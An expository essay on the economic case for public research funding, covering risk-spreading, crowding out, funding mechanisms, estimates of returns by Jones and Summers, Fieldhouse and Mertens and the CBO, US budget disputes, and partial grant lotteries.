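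The Google team wanted to improve machine translation, so its work was not basic research as the OECD defines it either. Google paid for it because it had a translation service to improve. A firm will pay for research with large spillovers if it can see in advance that its own share of the benefits will be big enough. Google had no comparable reason to pay for the study of how algae swim.

Google could have kept the design secret, and a firm that has seen rivals profit from its published research may keep later work secret. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had begun to hold back some papers for competitive reasons. Secrecy gives the firm a larger share of the value, but fewer people can build on the work.

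### Spreading risk over taxpayers

Arrow returned to the subject in 1970 with the economist Robert Lind. They argued that a government can ignore the risk of a project and look only at its expected payoff, because it divides the gain or loss among so many people. If a person's gain or loss has a standard deviation of σ, the person would pay roughly ½*A*σ² to be rid of the risk, where *A* measures how much he or she dislikes risk. When *n* people share a project equally, each bears σ/*n*, so the cost of the risk to all of them together is

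*n* × ½*A*(σ/*n*)² = ½*A*σ²/*n*

As *n* grows, this falls towards zero. Take a project with a standard deviation of $100 million, and let *A* be 0.00004, a plausible value for somebody with an income of $50,000. If 10,000 people share the project, its risk costs them $20 million in total. If 100 million taxpayers share it, the risk costs them $2,000.

Arrow and Lind's result depends on many people sharing the risk of each investment, so it applies even to a single project. They wrote that it holds "not because the government is able to pool investments", in a passage quoted in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979). People sometimes confuse this sharing with the benefit of funding many projects. *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* (Gollier, 2025), for example, attributes the result to the government's ability to pool a large number of investments.

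*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, by Foldes and Rees, sets out several conditions that the theorem requires. The government must collect all the project's benefits, pay all its costs and share out the difference through taxes. The project's return must be unrelated to people's other income, and each person's share must become negligible as the population grows.

Basic research is a poor fit for the last of these. Taxpayers divide the cost, but each person can have all of the knowledge. Suppose a medical discovery could be worth $1,000 more or less than expected to each of 100 million people, and each would pay $20 to remove the uncertainty. Together they would pay $2 billion, and a larger population would pay more. Foldes and Rees raise this objection for all public goods, the economists' term for things such as national defence that benefit everybody at once.

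Gollier thinks most public projects fail the condition about income. A new railway is worth most when the economy is booming and people are already well off, so its benefits should have a higher discount rate, the annual percentage by which a funder marks down future benefits. France, which he says is the only country to require such an adjustment, starts from 1.2% a year and adds 2 percentage points for a project whose benefits rise and fall in step with national consumption. If those rates applied for 40 years, a benefit of $1 million at the end would be worth $621,000 today without the adjustment and $284,000 with it.

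Much research is probably like the railway, because a method that saves 1% of costs is worth more in a richer economy. Pandemic research may be the opposite, since its results are worth most in a disaster. A government that ignored this difference would tend to overvalue cost-saving research and undervalue pandemic research.

The state's advantage over private investors in spreading risk is also smaller than it looks. A large listed company may have a million shareholders, and sharing the same $100 million risk among them would cost only about $200,000. Shareholders can sell their shares and cannot lose more than they paid for them. *Institutional Economics Meets the Cost of Capital* stresses that taxpayers have neither protection. Firms may still be too cautious, because managers may lose their jobs over a failed project and so have more to fear than shareholders do. But spreading risk is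 a weak reason for public funding compared with the difficulty firms have in capturing the benefits of research. In the study with ten possible industries, a firm that didn't mind risk would still refuse to pay.

### Does public money displace private money?

The biochemist Terence Kealey rejects the case for public funding. In *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996), he argued that each dollar the state spends on research displaces more than a dollar of private funding, so total funding falls.

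Kealey cites Britain, which led the industrial revolution without much state support for science. Llewellyn Smith concedes that early steam power, metalworking and textile mills owed nothing to the new science of the seventeenth century, but replies that the same is not true of many later industries. The Cato Institute (2020), which favours limited government, traces Bush's reasoning to Francis Bacon, who suggested in 1605 that government money leads to science, science to technology, and technology to wealth. It denies that the evidence supported this chain in 1945.

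The objection is a fair criticism of the chain, but it does little to weaken Nelson and Arrow's argument, which requires only that some knowledge is useful and hard to sell. The argument would hold even if technology led to science as often as the reverse. Nelson himself came to think so. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he recalls that he stopped believing basic researchers take no interest in practical problems after studying the transistor.

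A more serious challenge is that public funding may displace private research. A firm may drop a project because the state is paying for it, or the state may hire researchers whom firms would have employed. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that US federal spending raised scientists' pay considerably. Since the supply of scientists grows slowly, some of the money went to higher salaries instead of more research. He calculated that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves might be 30 to 50% too high.

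Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of statistical studies in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000). About a third of the studies found that public money replaced private money to some extent. The review was inconclusive, partly because many studies could not separate the effect of public money from the conditions that attracted it. A promising field may attract both governments and firms, which would make public money look more effective at raising private spending than it is.

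Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat estimated the effect of public grants on private patenting in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019). They used quirks in how the US National Institutes of Health divides its budget, which gave some areas of research more money than others of similar promise. An additional $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by private firms. If the grants had mainly displaced company research, the number of patents should have stayed the same or fallen. Akcigit and colleagues also find that public and private research strengthen each other, though this result comes from their model of the economy.

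The evidence is against Kealey's strong claim, at least for medical research, but Goolsbee's finding shows that a dollar of public money can add less than a dollar's worth of research. Public money should displace the most private money where firms would have done the same work anyway, so a subsidy for a better car engine is more likely to replace private spending than a grant to study algae.

### Why not leave it to other countries?

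Countries, like firms, can use discoveries that others paid for. Suppose that a study costs $10 million, its expected value to the world is $30 million, and each country benefits in proportion to its share of the world economy. A country with a quarter of the world economy can expect to gain $7.5 million, so it should refuse to pay if it considers only its own taxpayers. A country with 1% can expect to gain $300,000. The argument against relying on firms to fund research therefore also applies to governments that consider only their own taxpayers.

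In the 1980s many Americans thought Japan was succeeding in this way. It spent 2.9% of national income on R&D, compared with 2.7% in the United States, but companies provided 81% of the money and little of it went to basic research. Meanwhile, Japanese firms were taking over markets for advanced products such as memory chips.

Llewellyn Smith doubts that neglecting basic research explained Japan's success. By 1990 Japan was investing 19% of its national income in factories, equipment and the like, compared with 10% in the United States, which is enough to explain its fast growth. Its economy then faltered, and in 1996 its government planned to raise science funding by half over five years. He does not claim that weak basic research caused the slowdown. Japan was unusual in too many other ways for its case alone to settle whether neglecting basic research helps or harms an economy.

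There are better reasons to expect a country to benefit from its own research. Scientists trained on basic problems often go on to work in local industry, and companies gather near universities, as they did around Stanford and Boston. A country, like a firm, also needs people who can understand discoveries made elsewhere. If the country with a quarter of the world economy captured an extra 10% of the study's value through these advantages, its gain would rise to $10.5 million, barely enough to make the study worth funding.

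These advantages give a small country good reason to keep some active scientists in most important fields, but less reason to pay for an expensive project whose results will be public. Governments can share the cost of such projects by treaty. CERN's member states, for example, contribute roughly in proportion to their national incomes.

### Grants, patents, prizes, tax credits and gifts

Even if firms will pay too little for basic research, that alone does not justify state grants, because there are other ways to support it. A government can also strengthen patents, offer prizes or cut taxes for firms that do research, and philanthropists may pay without help from the state.

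| | When the researcher gets the money | What somebody must know beforehand | Who can use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grant** | Before the work | Whether the proposal is good | Everyone, if the researcher publishes |
| **Patent** | After sales begin | That a product is likely to follow | Whoever pays, until the patent expires |
| **Prize** | After success | What counts as success | Depends on the rules |
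| **Tax credit** | Usually within a year or two | What the firm hopes to gain | The firm, unless it publishes |
| **Gift** | Usually before the work | What the donor cares about | Everyone, if the researcher publishes |

A patent normally lasts 20 years from the application. The first laser came 43 years after Einstein's 1917 paper on stimulated emission. Even if the law had allowed a patent on stimulated emission, it would have expired more than two decades before there was a laser to collect royalties on. Llewellyn Smith thinks the research behind quantum mechanics would have been a bad commercial investment even for someone who knew how it would turn out.

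Patents on basic findings can also obstruct the people most likely to find a use for them. Nelson assumed in 1959 that nobody could patent such findings, and later admitted he was wrong. Early in the twentieth century, a US court had allowed a patent on purified adrenaline, reasoning that it never occurs pure in nature, and by 2006 companies held patents on isolated genes. Nelson objected that technology advances fastest when many people try competing ideas, and that the owner of a patent on basic science can decide who gets to try. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that isolated human genes are not patentable, but the law still does not clearly separate discoveries from inventions.

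A prize's rules can require that the result be free for everyone to use, and the funder pays only for success. Prizes work best when people can describe the goal in advance. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, a goal any sailor could have explained. Nobody could have offered a prize for the laser in 1917. A committee can reward a discovery after its value becomes clear, as the Nobel committees do, but a scientist can't buy equipment with a prize that may come 40 years later.

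Tax credits let firms choose the projects, which is useful when firms know more than officials do. But a credit doesn't change which projects suit a firm best. In the example with ten industries, the firm expected $1.2 million from a study costing $10 million, so the state would have to cover 88% of the cost before the firm would agree. The firm could then keep the result to itself. Akcigit and colleagues find that a uniform subsidy mostly encourages applied research, which, judging by their model, firms already do too much of. In the model, the best policy is for the state to pay 49% of the cost of firms' basic research and 11% of the cost of their applied research. Firms would then have a motive to call their applied work basic, though in the model the policy still helps if they mislabel less than about half of it.

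Philanthropy avoids most of these problems. Arrow concluded that research needs money from "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", and the Carlsberg and Rockefeller money behind quantum mechanics came from such agencies. Donors can move quickly and back work that official committees dislike. But the amount they give may not match the value of the research, and donors, like firms, can leave a project for others to fund. Taxation solves the second problem by making everybody contribute.

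Grants pay researchers before anyone knows what their work is good for, and leave the results free for anyone to use. Their main weakness is that researchers get the money whether or not the work succeeds. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, the economist Charles Hitch described how a change in the way the US military bought aircraft led to a similar problem. Before the Second World War, companies built competing prototypes at their own expense. Later the Air Force chose among drawings and paid the winner's costs, so companies promised too much, and officials tended to pick the most optimistic proposal. Grant applicants face a similar temptation to promise too much. Arrow thought the prospect of further contracts would keep people reasonably honest, since funders can look at what they did with the last one. But funders can judge whether past research was careful more easily than whether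 it was useful, which may become clear only after the researcher has retired.

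## What public research has returned on average

The value of research as a whole is easier to estimate than the value of a single grant, because a country's output already includes many of the gains. If a study of crystals leads to a better radio, and the radio helps a trucking firm cut its costs, the saving raises gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces, whoever benefits. Nobody has to trace the saving back to the study to count it. Government statistics also cover spending on research, including projects that failed.

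The fifth premise of the argument for public funding is that the total gain exceeds the cost. Economists first tested this on single technologies. In 1958 Zvi Griliches added up several decades of American spending on hybrid corn research, compared it with the value of the extra corn, and found a gain of $7 for each dollar spent. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, point out that hybrid corn was a success and that economists rarely study failures this way. The method also doesn't work for discoveries such as electricity, which have too many uses to add up.

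### Private, social, average and marginal returns

Economists use the word "return" for several different things:

- The **private return** is the gain to whoever paid for the research.
- The **social return** is the gain to society as a whole, including the payer.
- The **average return** is the total gain divided by the total spending.
- The **marginal return** is the gain from the next dollar.

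A high average return on research doesn't show that a budget should grow. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on research that is worth $50 billion to society. The average social return is $5 per dollar. But if the last $1 billion produced only $500 million of that value, the marginal return is about 50 cents per dollar, and the government should have spent less.

Some economists express returns in dollars of benefit per dollar spent, after discounting future benefits to their present value. Others give an annual rate, like the interest on a savings account. The same research can look different on the two measures, especially if its benefits arrive late.

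### Stopping research for a year

Jones and Summers avoid tracing individual discoveries by imagining that a country stops all research for one year, then resumes the projects it had planned. The country saves a year's research spending, but every later discovery arrives a year late, so in each future year the country is poorer by one year's growth.

Let *g* be the growth rate of income per person, *r* the discount rate, and *x*/*y* the share of output that goes to research. Losing a fraction *g* of output every year for ever is as bad as losing *g*/*r* of one year's output now, so

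benefit per dollar = (*g*/*r*) / (*x*/*y*)

In the United States, income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year over the long run, and R&D takes about 2.7% of output. With a discount rate of 5%, the result is

(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = 0.36 / 0.027 ≈ 13.3

A dollar spent on research therefore produces $13.30 of benefits. The figure is $9.50 at a discount rate of 7% and $19 at 3.5%. Benefits would equal costs at a discount rate of 67%, which is the annual return by this calculation.

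Jones and Summers then look for reasons why the figure might be too high or too low. They estimate that product development takes about three years to pay off, applied research six and basic research 20. The average delay, weighted by spending, is 6.5 years. They also consider that many ideas are useless until somebody pays to build them into new equipment, as when a better microprocessor has to go into a computer. Some growth may need no investment, as at a Swedish ironworks where productivity seemed to rise just because the workers gained experience. The figure could also be too low, because price statistics tend to miss improvements in quality, which makes measured growth too low, and because GDP leaves out the value of living longer.

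| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.60 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Costs include firms' net investment in buildings and equipment | $5.30 |
| Costs include all investment that raises capital per worker | $4.00 |
| The same, and half of growth needs no investment | $2.00 |
| True growth is 0.65 percentage points higher than measured | $18.10 |
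| Benefits include longer lives, cautiously valued | $15.80 |

They conclude that a conservative estimate is about $5 and that even very cautious assumptions seldom give less than $4. This seems a little too confident. Using a 7% discount rate, one of the official rates they mention, in the $2.00 case lowers the benefit to about $1.40. That is still a gain, but a modest error could eliminate it. But this combination of assumptions leaves out the corrections that would raise the figure.

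A more basic weakness is that the calculation assumes growth depends on research and cannot test whether it does. For a poor country that spends 0.5% of its output on research and grows by 4% a year, the formula gives a benefit of $160 per dollar. This is absurd, because such a country grows mainly by adopting foreign technology. The United States uses foreign research too. Jones and Summers try to account for this by treating the members of the OECD as one economy, but the uncorrected benefit then rises to $31.80. Some of that presumably comes from poorer members catching up.

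The calculation also covers all research, public and private. The federal government paid for only about 18% of American R&D in 2022, and businesses paid for 75%. Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that this approach cannot show whether government research does better or worse than the average. If the average return is $5 per dollar, federal research could return nothing and the rest $6.10, or federal research could return $20 and the rest $1.70.

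### What happened when Congress changed the budget

Measuring the return on public research alone requires finding out what happens when public spending changes and everything else stays the same. This is difficult because governments don't change their budgets at random. If Congress spends more on research during a boom, productivity may rise afterwards because of the boom.

Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, since revised several times), looked for changes in funding that were free of this problem. They collected Congress's research appropriations for the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Their companion paper, *A Narrative Analysis of Federal Appropriations for Research and Development*, covers fiscal years 1947 to 2019. They studied the history of each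 major change and, with statistical adjustments, isolated changes that were mostly unexpected and plausibly unrelated to the state of the economy. They then tracked American productivity for 15 years after each one.

Their measure was total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. An unexpected increase in nondefense research funding had little effect at first, but productivity rose gradually and was clearly higher 8 to 15 years later. The number of patents, researchers and new science doctorates also rose. An increase large enough to raise the government's stock of research capital by 1% eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%. (Research capital is past research spending, less an allowance for knowledge that has gone out of date.)

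Part of that 0.2% came from other things that changed at the same time, such as state spending on schools and roads. After removing the contribution of this public infrastructure, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that 1% more nondefense research capital raises output by about 0.06%. Such capital has averaged 3.9% of GDP since the war, so the annual return is roughly

0.06 / 0.039 ≈ 1.5

or 150%. Their own estimates range from 140% to 210%, depending on the method. In other words, an extra dollar of research capital adds between $1.40 and $2.10 to output each year while it lasts. They also credit nondefense public research with at least a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the war.

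These results are much better evidence about public research than the Jones and Summers calculation, because they come from changes in public budgets. But they depend heavily on the space programme, because most of the extra money in the data went to NASA, which accounted for only about 13% of nondefense research spending in 2024. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out changes in NASA's budget, the estimated effect on productivity is similar but less precise. The similarity is reassuring, but the lower precision means that the evidence on medical research and the NSF is weaker than the evidence for the headline figure.

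They found little sign that defence research raises productivity within 15 years. Military secrecy might prevent other people from using the results, and much of the money goes to developing particular weapons. The benefits may also take longer to appear. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the economic return on defence research, which accounts for about half of federal R&D.

Few other studies address the same question. In *Estimating the economic and budgetary effects of research investments*, Gullo, Page and colleagues (2024) draw some confidence from Arnaud Dyèvre, who linked federally funded patents to the performance of individual firms and reached similar conclusions by a quite different method. They also mention studies of single programmes at the NIH and the Department of Energy, in which firms captured at most half of the returns. Those studies are good evidence of spillovers, but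 they did not measure the effects on national productivity.

### Two methods at the Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) advises the US Congress on what its decisions will cost. In a July 2026 CBO working paper, Campbell and colleagues used two methods to estimate what would happen if Congress increased nondefense research funding by $30 billion a year (about a third) from 2027 to 2036.

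One method treats research as a stock of capital. Spending adds to the stock, which shrinks as old knowledge goes out of date, and the size of the stock affects productivity. The method does not account for what the money buys. Its estimates of the size and timing of the effect come mainly from Fieldhouse and Mertens. By this method, the gain in productivity peaks at 0.4% in 2047 and then starts to shrink.

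The other method starts from what the money is spent on. About 54% pays for people and 46% for things such as equipment and laboratories. Campbell and colleagues estimated how many extra researchers the money would employ, how many more people would earn doctorates, and how much a researcher with each level of education adds to productivity. They treated spending on equipment like any other investment.

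| Change per federal dollar, over 30 years | Research as capital | Following the money | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government borrows the money** | | | |
| Output | +$5.15 | +$1.98 | +$3.57 |
| Total deficit | +$2.64 | +$2.01 | +$2.32 |
| **Government cuts other spending** | | | |
| Output | +$5.41 | +$2.24 | +$3.82 |
| Total deficit | +$0.42 | −$0.20 | +$0.11 |

The capital method gives a much larger gain because it includes anything that raised productivity after past increases in funding, even if nobody can explain how. Following the money counts only the effects that Campbell and colleagues could model. They left out postdoctoral training, for example, because they had no evidence on how much it adds. They also relied on a finding by Fieldhouse and Mertens that extra funding increases the number of researchers for only about ten years. The benefit from better-educated researchers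 grows slowly and continues after 2056, but the 30-year calculation ends that year.

CBO has to give Congress a single figure, so Campbell and colleagues averaged the two methods' quite different results to get $3.57. The methods are not fully independent, because both take important figures from Fieldhouse and Mertens.

An annual return of 150% may seem hard to reconcile with a total of $5 per dollar, but most of the difference comes from delay and from knowledge going out of date. Suppose that a dollar of research starts to pay after eight years, that the knowledge then loses 7% of its value each year, and that the discount rate is also 7%. Its present value is roughly

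1.5 / (0.07 + 0.07) × e^(−0.07 × 8) ≈ 6.1

or about $6. If knowledge lost value at 16% a year, the standard rate in the national accounts, the same sum would give only $3.70. CBO uses 7% because the standard rate describes how fast an owner's profits decline, while other people may go on using an idea long after that. This is reasonable, but the office had to infer its rate from how quickly patents stop attracting citations, and its estimates ran from 4% to 12%.

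CBO's estimate has also fallen by about half in a year. Its *Preliminary Analysis of How Federal Investment in Nondefense Research and Development Affects the Economy* (2025) put the gain from the same increase at $7.00 to $7.60 per dollar. In that analysis, research raised output permanently, while in the later one the gains under the capital method eventually fade. The drop came from revised assumptions, not from a new discovery about the economy, and another revision could change the figure again.

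### Why the deficit rises when output does

Public research doesn't pay for itself in the government's budget, even though each dollar spent adds $3.57 to output, because the government collects only part of that gain in tax. Over 30 years, the stronger economy returns about 35 cents of each borrowed dollar to the budget, leaving a cost of 65 cents before interest. Interest adds another $1.67. Faster growth and heavier borrowing both raise interest rates, and the government pays the higher rates on its existing debt as it renews its loans.

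If Congress pays for the research by cutting other spending, it costs the treasury only 11 cents per dollar over 30 years. The budget would gain 37 cents per dollar before interest, but interest on the existing debt still turns that gain into a cost.

In its 2025 analysis, CBO had expected interest rates to fall slightly in the long run. On that assumption, it projected that the extra research would reduce deficits over 30 years even if the government borrowed to pay for it. Any claim that research funding pays for itself, or that it never could, therefore depends as much on a forecast of interest rates as on evidence about science.

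The effect on the treasury is a poor test of whether research is worthwhile. A road or a vaccine can be worth far more to the public than it costs without returning the money in taxes. But the $3.57 of extra output overstates the net gain, because in CBO's model people also give up free time to work more hours and firms spend money to build more factories.

The delay makes research look much worse over a short period. In the first ten years, each borrowed dollar adds only 48 cents to output, and some of that is the usual effect of higher government spending. A politician judging the programme after a decade would reasonably conclude that it had lost money.

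### The next dollar

A finance ministry deciding whether to raise its research budget needs the marginal return. Jones and Summers estimate it by adding two numbers to their model. One, written σ, describes how much extra research speeds up progress. If σ is 1, doubling research doubles the rate of progress. If σ is 0.23, doubling research raises it by only 17%, perhaps because the new researchers repeat what others are already doing. The other number, θ, describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is above zero if they help, as the invention of calculus did, and below zero if the easy discoveries have gone and each new one takes more work. The marginal return is then the average return multiplied by

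σ / (1 + (σ − θ)(*g*/*r*))

If σ is 0.9 and θ is 0, this comes to 0.9 / (1 + 0.9 × 0.36), or 0.68, so the next dollar is worth $9.00 when the average dollar is worth $13.30. Nobody knows the true values of σ and θ, but only some combinations fit the growth that actually occurred. Across the range that Jones and Summers tried, the next dollar is worth between 28% and 86% of the average one. If the same percentages apply to their cautious average of $4.00, the next dollar is worth between about $1.10 and $3.40.

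The difficulty of predicting research is a reason to expect the marginal return to be fairly close to the average. Review scores are poor predictors of which of the better proposals will succeed, so the proposals that just miss out are probably about as good as many of those that get funded. Jones and Summers make this argument, and Campbell and colleagues treat it as one reason to assume that each extra dollar does as much good as the one before. The argument is much less convincing for a very large budget increase, which would have to fund proposals that reviewers can tell are weak. Campbell and colleagues do not extend their assumption beyond $30 billion a year.

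The studies of past budget changes come closer to measuring a marginal return than the calculation about stopping research does, because they estimate the effect of additional money. But they average that effect over some 70 years, and the return on space research in 1962 may not be a good guide to the return on cell biology in 2027.

### Benefits and research that the estimates leave out

More than half of federal nondefense research money goes to health, and medical research mainly aims to help people live longer and feel better. GDP captures little of this benefit. A drug that gives retired people five more years of life may add almost nothing to output, although most people would consider it one of the best results research could have. According to Jones and Summers, William Nordhaus estimated that the yearly gains from rising life expectancy in the United States had been worth more than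 the growth in everything people bought. Research accounts for only part of those gains, but even a small part would add a lot to CBO's figures.

CBO also leaves out the benefits to other countries. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate that the worldwide return to American nondefense research is about twice the domestic return. If so, Americans receive about half of the productivity gains, which is more than their share of the world economy. This weakens the case for the United States leaving research to other countries, though a smaller country might keep much less of the gains from its own research.

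There is little evidence on basic research by itself. Gullo and colleagues report that in 2015 it made up about 25% of federal R&D and 28% of NASA's, while about half of NASA's R&D money went to development. Estimates that depend on NASA's budget therefore mostly reflect rockets and spacecraft. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in nondefense funding shifted money towards basic research, which hints that it contributed to the gains, but they did not estimate its effect separately. Basic research also takes the longest to produce returns. A 15-year follow-up of Einstein's work on stimulated emission, for example, would have missed the laser.

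Some of the sharpest criticism of this evidence comes from people who support public research. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, published a list of eleven unanswered questions in June 2026. Writing on its behalf, Mohsin (2026) says in *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development* that existing methods produce "wildly different estimates". Her main complaints are that economists concentrate on what is easy to count, such as patents and profits, and "rarely, if ever" establish rigorously enough what would have happened without the money. She also objects that they seldom talk to the officials who write the budgets, who often have to decide with little good evidence.

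The second complaint is the most serious. It is a little unfair to Fieldhouse and Mertens, who designed their study to answer that question for the country as a whole, but it is fair when applied to a single agency or programme. An NSF official cannot learn from any of these estimates what would have happened without the agency's chemistry grants.

Mohsin also says that economists systematically understate the value of research by ignoring its social and environmental benefits. That is probably true of medical research, but it is harder to be sure about research in general, because output figures also leave out many harms. The figures also come from a limited period. A few discoveries may provide much of the value, so the average could be very different over another period of the same length.

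### The dispute over the American budget

These estimates became politically important when the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NIH's budget by about 40% and the NSF's by more than half for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress instead passed spending laws early in 2026 that gave the NIH slightly more than the year before and cut the NSF by about 3%. The administration then proposed further cuts for 2027.

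Such cuts would depart from past practice. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) found that when earlier governments reduced the deficit, most of the cuts to research fell on defence, while non-defence research was not cut or even grew. They warn that cutting non-defence research instead could do more harm to growth. Congress authorised larger research budgets in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but in 2024 it gave the agencies over $7 billion less than the act allowed. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that providing the full amounts would raise American productivity by 0.2 to 0.4% after seven years or more.

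CBO's figures can be used to argue for or against cutting research, depending on the period considered. CBO estimates that if Congress cut nondefense research by $30 billion a year for ten years and used the savings to borrow less, deficits over 30 years would be $491 billion lower in present value, and output would be $841 billion lower. In the first ten years the cut would look like a success, because deficits would fall by $240 billion and output by only $104 billion. Most of the lost output would come later, after the politicians who voted for the cut had left office.

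The estimates also assume that a cut would fall on all the agencies in proportion to their current spending, but the administration's proposed cuts were far less even. Of the two big science agencies, the NSF stood to lose the larger share of its budget, and 88% of its research money went to basic research in 2015. Economists can roughly estimate what the country would lose by shrinking nondefense research as a whole, but they have very little evidence about what it would lose by halving the NSF's budget.

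## Funding rules built on the argument, and where it gives no guidance

An agency with a fixed budget still has to choose among proposals, although its reviewers are poor at ranking the better ones. Some funders have tried choosing by lottery, some give researchers long grants without asking for a detailed plan, and some let managers cancel projects that are going badly. Others have proposed reserving money for work with no stated goal. These rules rely on different assumptions about what people can foresee.

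### Partial lotteries

Adrien Peyrache, a neuroscientist at McGill University, reviews applications for Canada's health research agency. In *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (The Transmitter, 2026), he recalls that his committee was discussing some applications for the fourth or fifth time and still had not funded them. He and his colleagues are trying to introduce a lottery in a small sleep research programme.

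In a *partial lottery*, reviewers reject the weak proposals and a random draw decides among the rest. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed one for the NIH. If the NIH could afford to fund 10% of applications, reviewers would pick out the best 20 to 30%, and a computer would choose among these at random. Applicants who were not chosen could enter the next draw four months later without rewriting anything. Fang and Casadevall assume that experts can recognise a hopeless application but cannot rank the good ones. As evidence, they cite an Australian study in which 59% of funded grants could have missed out because of random variation in reviewers' scores.

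New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a partial lottery for one type of grant since 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only near the cut-off, by a method that Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, describe. It estimates each proposal's quality from the scores, with a range to allow for error. Suppose it can fund two of these five proposals:

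| Proposal | Estimated quality | Range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 5.1–5.9 | Fund |
| B | 4.8 | 4.4–5.2 | Draw lots |
| C | 4.7 | 4.3–5.1 | Draw lots |
| D | 4.5 | 4.1–4.9 | Draw lots |
| E | 3.5 | 3.1–3.9 | Reject |

The second-highest estimate, 4.8, becomes the provisional cut-off. A's whole range lies above it and E's lies below it. The other three ranges include it, so one of those proposals is chosen by lottery for the remaining place.

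Drawing lots does not raise a funder's expected payoff, even when the funder can't tell which proposal is better. If the funder's best estimates are $10 million for one proposal and $8 million for another, choosing by coin toss has an expected payoff of $9 million, which is $1 million less than funding the first. If both estimates are $9 million, the coin toss has the same expected payoff as choosing either proposal. Goldberg and colleagues prove more generally that a funder who knows all the probabilities can always do at least as well without a lottery.

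One defense of funding by lottery applies under deep uncertainty, when a funder knows that one of two proposals is better but cannot put any probability on which. A fixed rule might be certain to pick the worse one, whereas a coin toss has a 50% chance of picking the better one, whichever it is. This is a sound reason for a funder who wants to guard against the worst case, but an agency that makes thousands of grants may care more about the average result.

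A lottery may also lower the average number of citations per grant. In the NIH data that Fang, Bowen and Casadevall analysed, each one-point increase in percentile score was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. If the NIH funded the top 10% of applications, their average score would be about 5. If it drew lots among the top 20%, the average score would be about 10, and each grant would attract about 48 fewer citations on average, roughly a sixth of the mean for all grants. Part of that gap probably reflects changes over time rather than reviewers' skill, but there is no good reason to assume that the true loss is zero.

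Savings on administration would not make up for a loss of that size. The NIH was spending $110 million a year on its review centre in 2016, less than 0.4% of its budget. Applicants' time is worth far more, and a lottery could save some of it. Fang and Casadevall consider fairness the main advantage, because a random draw cannot favour a reviewer's friends or a famous laboratory, though reviewers can still favour them in the first stage.

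### What the lotteries have shown so far

New Zealand's lottery also created an experiment, because chance alone decided which shortlisted researchers got money. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 of them for an average of 3.8 years in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (2024). The winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. The result for papers is compatible with anything from a third fewer to 39% more, so the trial was too small to reveal much. It also tested whether winning a grant helps a researcher, not whether a lottery picks better projects than a committee.

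The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the UK, began using a partial lottery for small grants in 2022. According to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, so most of the change came from who applied. Applications also rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 per round. Unless the budget grew as fast, a larger share of applicants spent time on proposals that were not funded. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to learn about the research itself.

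A German foundation holds a lottery before peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, report that in 2024 the foundation received 6,033 short outlines, drew 500 at random, and invited full proposals from the winners. Reviewers then chose 152 of these proposals. The process cost an estimated €4.19 million in people's time, compared with €13.13 million for ordinary peer review. Women received 47% of the awards, up from 38% two years earlier, although the earlier round was first come, first served, which is an unusual baseline. The scheme funds new ideas in university teaching, so it is not direct evidence about research.

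This foundation discards about nine ideas in ten before anyone judges them. That makes sense only if writing and reviewing proposals takes a lot of effort relative to the value of reviewers' judgment. Applicants were almost evenly divided on whether they preferred this approach.

One objection to lotteries is that applicants will develop their ideas less thoroughly. *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* calls this concern "highly convincing", while *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* counts shorter preparation as a benefit. Both could be right, since only some of the work that goes into a proposal improves the research.

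Partial lotteries still require reviewers to weed out weak proposals, and language models may be making that harder by helping weak proposals read well. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that, in a European Union fellowship scheme, only about 5% of proposals now score below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in previous years. The change coincided with the spread of AI writing tools.

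### Golden tickets

A funder that averages reviewers' scores may reject a proposal that one reviewer loves and the others dislike. Since 2017 the Villum Foundation in Denmark has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a *golden ticket*, which guarantees funding for a proposal of the reviewer's choice. The NSF proposed its own trials of golden tickets in its budget request for 2027.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested ways of choosing extra papers from 10,625 that a machine-learning conference had rejected. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers by taking the rejected ones with the best average scores, those papers would have ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than papers drawn at random. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than a random draw.

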